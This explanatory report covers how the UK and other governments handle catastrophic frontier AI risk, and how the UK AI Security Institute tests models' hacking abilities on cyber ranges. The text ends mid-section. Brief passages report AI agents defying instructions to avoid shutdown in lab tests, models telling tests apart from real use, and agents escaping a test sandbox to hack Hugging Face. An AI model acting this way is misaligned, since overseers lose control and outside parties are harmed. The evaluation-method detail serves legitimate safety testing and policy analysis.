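# How national AI regulation handles catastrophic and frontier risk through safety evaluation bodies

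## What frontier AI risk is and which public bodies deal with it

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose models and the large-scale harm that people could do with them or that the models could cause without anyone intending it. Ordinary AI regulation is much broader, and existing agencies handle it within their own fields. For example, a medicines agency checks diagnostic software, and a financial regulator monitors automated lending. Since 2023, several governments have also set up safety evaluation bodies, whose staff test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Some of these bodies have the legal power to demand access to a model, while others test only what developers agree to show them.

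### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, generating code or operating a computer, whereas a narrow model might only read X-rays. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold has to rise as models improve, because one fixed at the level of November 2023 would now include many systems that are modest by current standards.

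Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) cover a broader range of systems in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They include specialised models and the software agents and robots that companies build on frontier models, and they decline to set any threshold for size or computing power. This approach suits a survey of risks better than a statute, because a company has to be able to tell in advance whether the law applies to it.

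Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or injury, or comparable economic or social damage, from one event or a chain of linked events. Governments most often cite four such risks: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power, water and payments.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply knowledge that used to take years of specialist training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. This is weaker than a finding that novices can now do so. They add that the need for materials and equipment may still hold people back, though how much is hard to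 measure. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also lists the extent of the danger as an open question.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. On 15 May 2026 the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority warned jointly that the hacking abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed and lower cost. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), they saw a threat to financial stability as well as to individual firms. Central banks choose such words carefully, so the statement is good evidence that governments take the risk seriously. It may also help explain why governments wanted new institutions. The three bodies advised British companies to plan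 for the risk and reduce it, but financial supervisors have power over banks and insurers and not, in that role, over the companies that train the models.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. By July 2026, the United Nations panel saw growing evidence of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) violating their instructions, in some laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Such violations are the same kind of failure as loss of control, though they fall far short of escaping human direction altogether.

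Unlike the other categories, critical infrastructure is defined by what breaks rather than how. Hackers using a frontier model could bring down an electricity grid, and so could a faulty AI system that the grid's operator had put in charge of switching. Qiao and colleagues count critical systems among the areas where AI has already done tangible harm, and treat catastrophic risk as a separate class whose triggers remain poorly understood. Their scheme would put a grid failure and a runaway system in different classes, but the two overlap a good deal for a government planning its response.

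### Three ways to regulate AI

Under a principles-based framework, a government publishes broad aims, such as safety and fairness, and leaves existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Britain is the standard example. The government needs no new statute, and each regulator can adapt the aims to an industry it knows. The approach works poorly for risks that fall outside every regulator's field.

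Sectoral regulation consists of binding rules for one field, enforced by a specialist regulator. The United Nations panel notes, for example, that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved several AI-based digital assistants for mental health. The panel also reports that at least 24 per cent of American adults turn to AI chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that people widely use general-purpose products for mental health, well before there is any consensus on how to regulate them. Rules for medical products apply to products sold for a medical purpose. People may use the same general-purpose model to seek therapy or information about a pathogen, so it has no single purpose for a regulator to approve.

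The remaining option is one law covering all AI, of which the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Such a law usually sets heavier duties for riskier uses, and it can place some duties directly on the developer of a general-purpose model. This closes the gap between sectors, but lawmakers have to write definitions and duties for a technology that changes faster than they can amend them. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

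Few countries use only one approach. Voluntary commitments often cover what the law does not. For example, six US companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

### Measuring, setting standards, enforcing and responding

Whichever approach a country takes, its government has to perform four functions. Measuring a model means finding out what it can do and how easily its safeguards fail, which requires scientists, computing power and access to the model. Setting standards means deciding how developers should run their tests and which results are acceptable. Enforcing rules means making developers act, under threat of a penalty or a ban if necessary. Responding to incidents means collecting reports when something goes wrong, warning others who may be exposed and limiting the damage.

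A safety evaluation body may only have the power to evaluate AI systems, or may need an invitation even to do that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its more than 100 technical staff evaluate risks to national security and public safety and advise policymakers. It does not grant licences or levy fines. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but others decide what to do next.

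The United Nations panel found that developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine. Measurement is useful even on its own, because a state with its own testers can at least check a company's account of its model against their results.

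Incident response looks like the weakest function. Qiao and colleagues compared the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because confidential arrangements are common in security work and would not appear in public information.

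The gap between measuring and enforcing goes back to the first institutes. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park in England (UK government, 2023). The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They backed testing frontier models before and after release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, but no one took on a legal duty. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and some proposed "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. The UK government's *Chair's Summary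 of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) left both ideas to later summits.

### Where in a model's life a state can act

Developers first train the model. In the main phase, pre-training, they feed it an enormous amount of data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can do this, and those that can will have planned the size of the training run beforehand, so a government can require notice of it. The government could also test a half-trained model, as some participants at Bletchley suggested. An early test will miss things, though, because new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably and the later phases of training change what the model can do.

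The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it publicly or without ever doing so. Outsiders know least about this stage. A model can write the company's code and run its experiments for months before any customer sees it. During that time, an agent can escape human control or a thief can copy the model, and a rule that takes effect only on release comes too late to prevent either.

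Most public testing has concentrated on the release stage. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it, lets a government ask for better safeguards while the developer can still add them. However, according to Bengio and colleagues, performance in these tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

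Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, so release is also close to the last chance to intervene. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where no one monitors it. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a government persuades a company to keep a capability in a closed model, open models may match it about half a year later.

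Once people are using a model, sector regulators can play a larger role by setting conditions for a hospital, bank or grid operator that wants to rely on it. One suggestion at Bletchley was that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and block accounts, so a government can press it to act.

After an incident, a state can require a report, investigate the cause, warn other users and order a fix or a withdrawal. The United Nations panel notes that EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A withdrawal order works only if someone can still withdraw the model, which is no longer possible once its weights have been openly released.

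### Training compute

To act during training, a government needs a way of picking out the models that matter before anyone can test them. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Two quantities largely determine it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which training sets. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, from which the model learns. The usual approximation is

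training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

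Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 20,000 of them need about 4.5 million seconds for this, or 52 days.

This calculation appeals to lawmakers because a developer can do it before training starts, but the result is only a rough guide to danger. The formula assumes that every parameter works on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those models the calculation should count only that fraction. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens gets the same score but may behave quite differently. The formula also covers only pre-training, while Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from later refinement and from letting a model compute for longer when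 someone uses it.

Distillation makes the measure even less reliable. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student can gain much of the teacher's skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, on top of an undisclosed sum for pre-training. If the 400-billion-parameter model is the teacher, and the student has 8 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens of pre-training, the student's training compute is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the teacher's. Training on the teacher's answers adds very little to that.

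## Britain's principles-based framework and the risks it leaves out

Britain has no general AI statute and no licensing scheme for frontier models. Its policy still rests on a White Paper (a formal policy statement that ministers present to Parliament) from March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In it, the department asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

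- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and withstand attack throughout its life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for what the system does.
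- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful outcome.

The principles have no statutory force. A regulator that wants to apply the fairness principle to a lending model has to use its existing powers under financial or equality law, and if those powers do not cover the problem, the principle does not extend them. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2023) noted that regulators were to issue guidance within six to twelve months, with existing law as its legal basis.

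Ministers feared that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would hold back innovation and slow the state's response to later advances. They also trusted regulators to know their own industries. A chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, so the department chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles later on, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without such a duty. No government has since introduced one.

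### Why sector rules miss catastrophic risk

Because Britain regulates the uses of AI, a regulator can generally step in only when someone applies AI to something in its field, such as reading a scan or pricing a loan. A dangerous capability appears earlier, while a developer is training a general model that nobody has yet used. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He added that very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting or selling AI.

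Once the model is in use, hospitals, banks and schools may all build on it. Each regulator deals with its own sector's products, and none is responsible for the model underneath. In February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three regulators. According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the chair asked Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, whether anything fell through the gaps between them. Breeze said that nothing immediately sprang to mind, then mentioned chatbots and image generators at the edge of Ofcom's remit. That is a fair answer for the harms those three regulators deal with, which do not include biological weapons.

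Rules about use can also put duties on the wrong people. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie gives the example of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Frontier companies have the expertise to fix the problem in the model, once, for everyone, while a high-street firm that licenses the model does not. In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee similarly found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems.

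Developers do have reasons of their own to prevent a disaster, but they would bear only part of its cost. Suppose a release has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs society *H*, and the developer's total assets are *A*. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

In a hypothetical case, a developer worth £500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a £5 trillion disaster. Society's expected loss is £5 billion and the company's is £500 million. A company that counted only its own losses would refuse to pay £1 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth five times its price to society. In practice the company's expected loss may be even smaller, because victims would have to prove which model contributed and that its developer was at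 fault. The people who run these companies presumably do not want a pandemic either, so this example describes their financial incentive and does not predict how they will behave.

To correct that incentive, a regulator would need people who can test models and a right to access those models. Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but its powers apply to deployment and use within its sectors. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012. According to Wired-Gov, the Commons science committee concluded in May 2024 that regulators' funding was inadequate, especially compared with the leading developers' revenues, even those from Britain alone. Most of Britain's testing expertise is in the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, and other bodies hold the legal powers.

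Much sector regulation also relies on penalties after something has gone wrong. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Such a fine may well deter a company that expects to survive its mistakes, but it cannot undo the release of a pathogen or a model's weights. In 2023 ministers defended the framework by saying it would let them learn from experience and adapt. That approach is sensible for harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from.

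### Five regulators and one dangerous model

Suppose a company in Britain has finished training a general-purpose model and plans to release it in a month, but its own tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. This is the easiest case for British regulators because the developer is British, whereas most leading developers are American or Chinese.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can do almost nothing, because the developer does not intend the model for a medical purpose and the rules for medical devices therefore do not apply. If the company sold the model as a diagnostic tool, the agency could demand evidence that it diagnosed accurately, but that evidence would have no bearing on pathogens. In September 2026, a national commission recommended staged rollouts and stronger enforcement powers for the agency, but its subject was AI tools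 in healthcare (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026).

The Information Commissioner's Office can intervene much earlier, because data protection law applies whenever a company processes personal data, including during training. William Malcolm of the Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations must consult it about higher-risk processing, and that it would soon be able to require technical reports and compel witnesses. It could also order the developer to stop processing personal data unlawfully, which might delay the release. But all of this depends on finding a privacy problem. The genetic sequence of a virus is not personal data, and a model could comply fully with data protection law and still be lethal. Malcolm confirmed that the Office has no prior approval regime and no veto.

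Ofcom's online safety powers cover search engines and services on which users share content. A social network that wanted to add the model would first have to reassess the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could inspect that assessment. But this duty falls on the network, and a developer offering the model through its own private chat service might fall outside the regime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. They had not used these powers by October, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

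The Health and Safety Executive is a less obvious candidate for regulating these risks. IOSH's *Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation*, a notice from the safety profession's body, named the Executive as a regulator whose work the White Paper might affect, mainly because of AI in workplaces. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect the public, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that their business creates, and inspectors can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury. An inspector might argue that releasing an AI model can be such an activity. The argument is untested, and the developer would reply that any harm depended on a stranger committing a crime. The Executive has clearer authority over laboratories, which must notify it before they begin certain work with dangerous pathogens, but a novice working at home is unlikely to do so.

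The Financial Conduct Authority decides who may carry on activities such as giving investment advice, but publishing a general-purpose model is not one of them. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability. The Authority and the Bank of England can then make rules about the services that supplier sells to financial firms.

Unless the health and safety argument succeeded, none of the five could block the release on the grounds that the model helps people make pathogens. The AI Security Institute could test the model if the company agreed, and then advise ministers, who would have no dedicated power to stop the release.

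### What existing law does reach

The novice in this example would be committing a serious crime. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing or producing a biological weapon. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking, with penalties up to life for attacks that seriously damage human welfare or national security. That Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking.

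These offences depend on what a person intended, knew or believed, which makes them a poor fit for loss of control. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If no human wanted or expected such a break-in, prosecutors may struggle to convict anyone.

Product safety law applies to a car or a toy with AI inside, but it is less useful for a model that people use over the internet. This is because strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and software sold on its own probably does not count as goods. In a written answer from January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*), the minister Kanishka Narayan listed other rules that already apply to AI, on data protection, competition, equality and online safety. These rules deal mostly with everyday harms.

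Narayan later made the bolder claim that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from being forbidden to train. It can also train abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training happened in Britain.

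### The promised frontier AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, made a similar commitment. Rough found that by October 2026 the government had introduced no such legislation.

Ministers had meanwhile returned to something close to the 2023 position. In September 2025 Narayan told Parliament that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That wording left room for a frontier law, but none appeared. That December, Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation to prevent extinction* on a campaign for the government to keep its promise. In a Lords debate the following June, one peer complained that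 "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table as AI minister and abolished the technology department that had written the White Paper. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further with a private member's bill to ban the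 development of AI systems capable of overriding human authorities, backed by criminal penalties. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that such bills very rarely become law.

The government gave unclear signals about whether it would legislate. Narayan said at the Labour Party conference in late September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs about a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents,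 independent verification of how developers manage those risks, and the use of AI for good.

Speaking on the BBC, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a testing law six days after the reference to independent verification had suggested one might follow. Nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech, there was still no frontier AI bill, though a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered some new protections.

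### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Reynolds was turning down, among others, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises his own department. Their inquiry had opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November.

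The committee also cited the head of MI5, who has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. How close any of them has come to succeeding remains uncertain. The committee's main findings do not depend on the answer, because most of the ten gaps it identified in Britain's safety framework are missing powers or duties, which anyone can check against existing law.

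Four gaps in the framework limit what the government can find out. The government has no statutory power to access models, nobody has to independently verify developers' safety claims, and developers need not produce evidence of safety before release. Whistleblowers also lack sufficient protection, which matters because employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders about a model their company is using internally.

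Britain has also not defined which harms or levels of risk are unacceptable. If testers found that a model raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 5 to 15 per cent, no British rule would determine whether that was too much. The developer and the government could therefore accept the same result and still disagree about releasing the model.

If a developer and the government disagreed over deployment, the developer's view would prevail, because the government has no power to restrict or halt it. The committee also found insufficient controls on training, internal deployment and containment, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases such as open-weight models. The remaining two gaps arise after an incident, when developers have no general duty to report it and victims lack adequate means to hold anyone liable and obtain redress.

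The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doubted that any single remedy would be enough. It suggested combining targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would best address the problem of timing, because it could apply to a developer before anyone had used the model. But the duty would be difficult to enforce because, as the committee accepted, most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

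### The case for keeping the framework

Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to frontier AI if it required independent tests by law, because development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026) covers the same interview in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The worry is reasonable. If a developer withheld its newest model from Britain, British companies could not use it, even to defend their own networks, while criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack them. A pathogen made abroad with its help could also spread to Britain.

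However, any estimate of how likely developers are to withdraw is a guess, and several of the ten gaps have little to do with access. Britain could define unacceptable risks or protect whistleblowers without asking a foreign company to submit anything for testing. It could also start with developers on its own territory, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Reynolds's point is a strong argument against a British testing regime that no other country shares, but a much weaker one for leaving the other gaps open.

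Narayan defends the framework by arguing that expertise matters more than statutes. In his October speech, he recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate with four inspectors. The AI Security Institute supports this view well. A minister told the Commons in May 2026, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. A testing law without competent testers would have achieved less. But the factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and the institute has no equivalent power.

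Some defenders have doubted that catastrophic risk deserves this much attention. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reported that in 2024 a Lords committee called the government's fears for human existence exaggerated and wanted more focus on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation. That view was defensible at the time, but the two kinds of risk are now harder to separate. Cyberattacks are also one of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

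The framework's flexibility is its best feature, and for most AI the 2023 argument still holds up well. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to the White Paper consultation, then technology secretary Michelle Donelan wrote that regulators were creating measures suited to the risks in each sector. A medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI agency would. But Labour's 2024 promise concerned only a handful of companies, and a law limited to them could leave the rules for diagnostic software unchanged.

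## How the UK AI Security Institute tests a frontier model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023. It has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its purpose whenever they like. In February 2025 they renamed it and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than on bias or free speech. In December 2026 its website still listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham had abolished months earlier.

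In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million a year, nearly four times the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission. That is generous for a public body of its size, though developing one leading model can cost several times as much. AISI's technical staff includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it also means that some staff are checking their former employers.

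The staff work in specialist teams. A Cyber and Autonomous Systems team measures hacking ability, and a Model Transparency team studies how well people can follow what a model is doing. Other groups work on biological and chemical misuse, safeguards, and alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend). AISI also does research less directly related to catastrophe, such as a set of large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*.

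### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates the process. AISI cannot demand a model, so it first has to agree with the developer on which version the testers get, for how long, and what they may publish. A customer's version may refuse to hack anything, in which case testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about its abilities. For some capability tests, AISI therefore uses a version with the relevant safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply. This process depends on consent, as Britain's loss of early access in September 2026 showed.

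Next the testers need a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, what that person already has, and which steps they would struggle with alone. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers gave Mythos access to a network and explicitly told it to attack. This matches a criminal who has already found a way into a company's network and wants software to carry out the rest of the attack. It would be a poor match for a model that attacked without being told to.

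AISI chooses tasks based on the threat model, and uses two main kinds for hacking. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to recover a hidden string of characters, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to carry out a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. AISI started with adapted versions of public challenges. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute moved on to building its own ranges because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and took little account of defenders watching the network.

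Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. They write instructions, supply tools such as a command line, and let the model work in a loop, reading the result of each action before taking the next. They also limit how many tokens the model can use. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder challenges and 100 million for each run on a range. The model's results were still improving when it reached that limit, so the published scores probably understate what an attacker who could pay for more tokens could get from it.

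AISI runs its evaluations in Inspect, software that it wrote and released for free in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks with their correct answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that compares the model's answer with the correct one. If the model writes commands, Inspect runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from real systems, and logs every step. Another laboratory can change only the solver, which helps it work out how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the tools around it.

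A flag is simple to grade because a program can check the string. For ranges, AISI also counts how many steps the model completed. The Last Ones, the range on which AISI tested Mythos Preview, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. These averages would have been useful for comparing the models even if none had reached the end.

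AISI interprets the scores by comparing them with human work. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It sorts the shorter tasks into four levels, from those suited to someone with a technical background but little security training to those that usually require at least ten years' experience. These comparisons are useful, but the 20-hour estimate is weaker evidence than a timed trial with a group of experts would be.

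AISI reports its findings to the developer and the government, but treats decisions about what to publish as much less urgent. For example, it has tracked hacking ability since 2023 but published its first analysis of open-weight models only in 2026, using some results that had been internal until then. It has good reasons for this, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the published tests are typical of the unpublished ones.

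### From capture the flag to Zero Energy

Models have improved quickly on AISI's cyber tests. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview did so 73 per cent of the time. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which Mythos scored 68.6 per cent on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent. The two Mythos scores may differ because the task set changed. GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points on a small set of expert tasks is almost no evidence that it is the better model.

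Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack on The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten. Neither model could complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI interpreted Mythos's failure cautiously because the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the attempts tested little of its ability to attack the industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and The Last Ones in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

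Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. Nobody was defending them, they lacked much of the protective software that a careful company would install, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted weaknesses that led to the goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so a model had to find one that the designers had overlooked. Zorz (2026), in *AI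 models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security design. Corporate, management and research systems each had their own accounts and permissions, and administrators had a dedicated machine for sensitive work.

The testers gave each model a computer on the network and no passwords. They told it to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

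The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refer to the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An experienced human tester could easily charge more than either amount for a single day. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

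AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows. The systems lacked the latest security updates, the network was much smaller and simpler than most companies', and a mistake in setting up the range gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. In my reading of such tests, the most important weakness is usually the absence of people.

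Software protected the machines, but no security team was on duty, and in a real company someone might well notice 15 hours of intrusion. On the other hand, AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

The private testing company Irregular got more mixed results on different targets, real software and hardware that again had no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top class. A model that can break into a well-designed network therefore cannot necessarily break into every target. The NCSC still took the AISI result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in frontier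 models changes the risks for all organisations.

### What ten runs can show

Most of these results come from about ten runs, which is very few for measuring a rare event. Suppose a model has a true success rate *p* on some range, and each run is independent of the others. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see only failures, they can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a streak less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is

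*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

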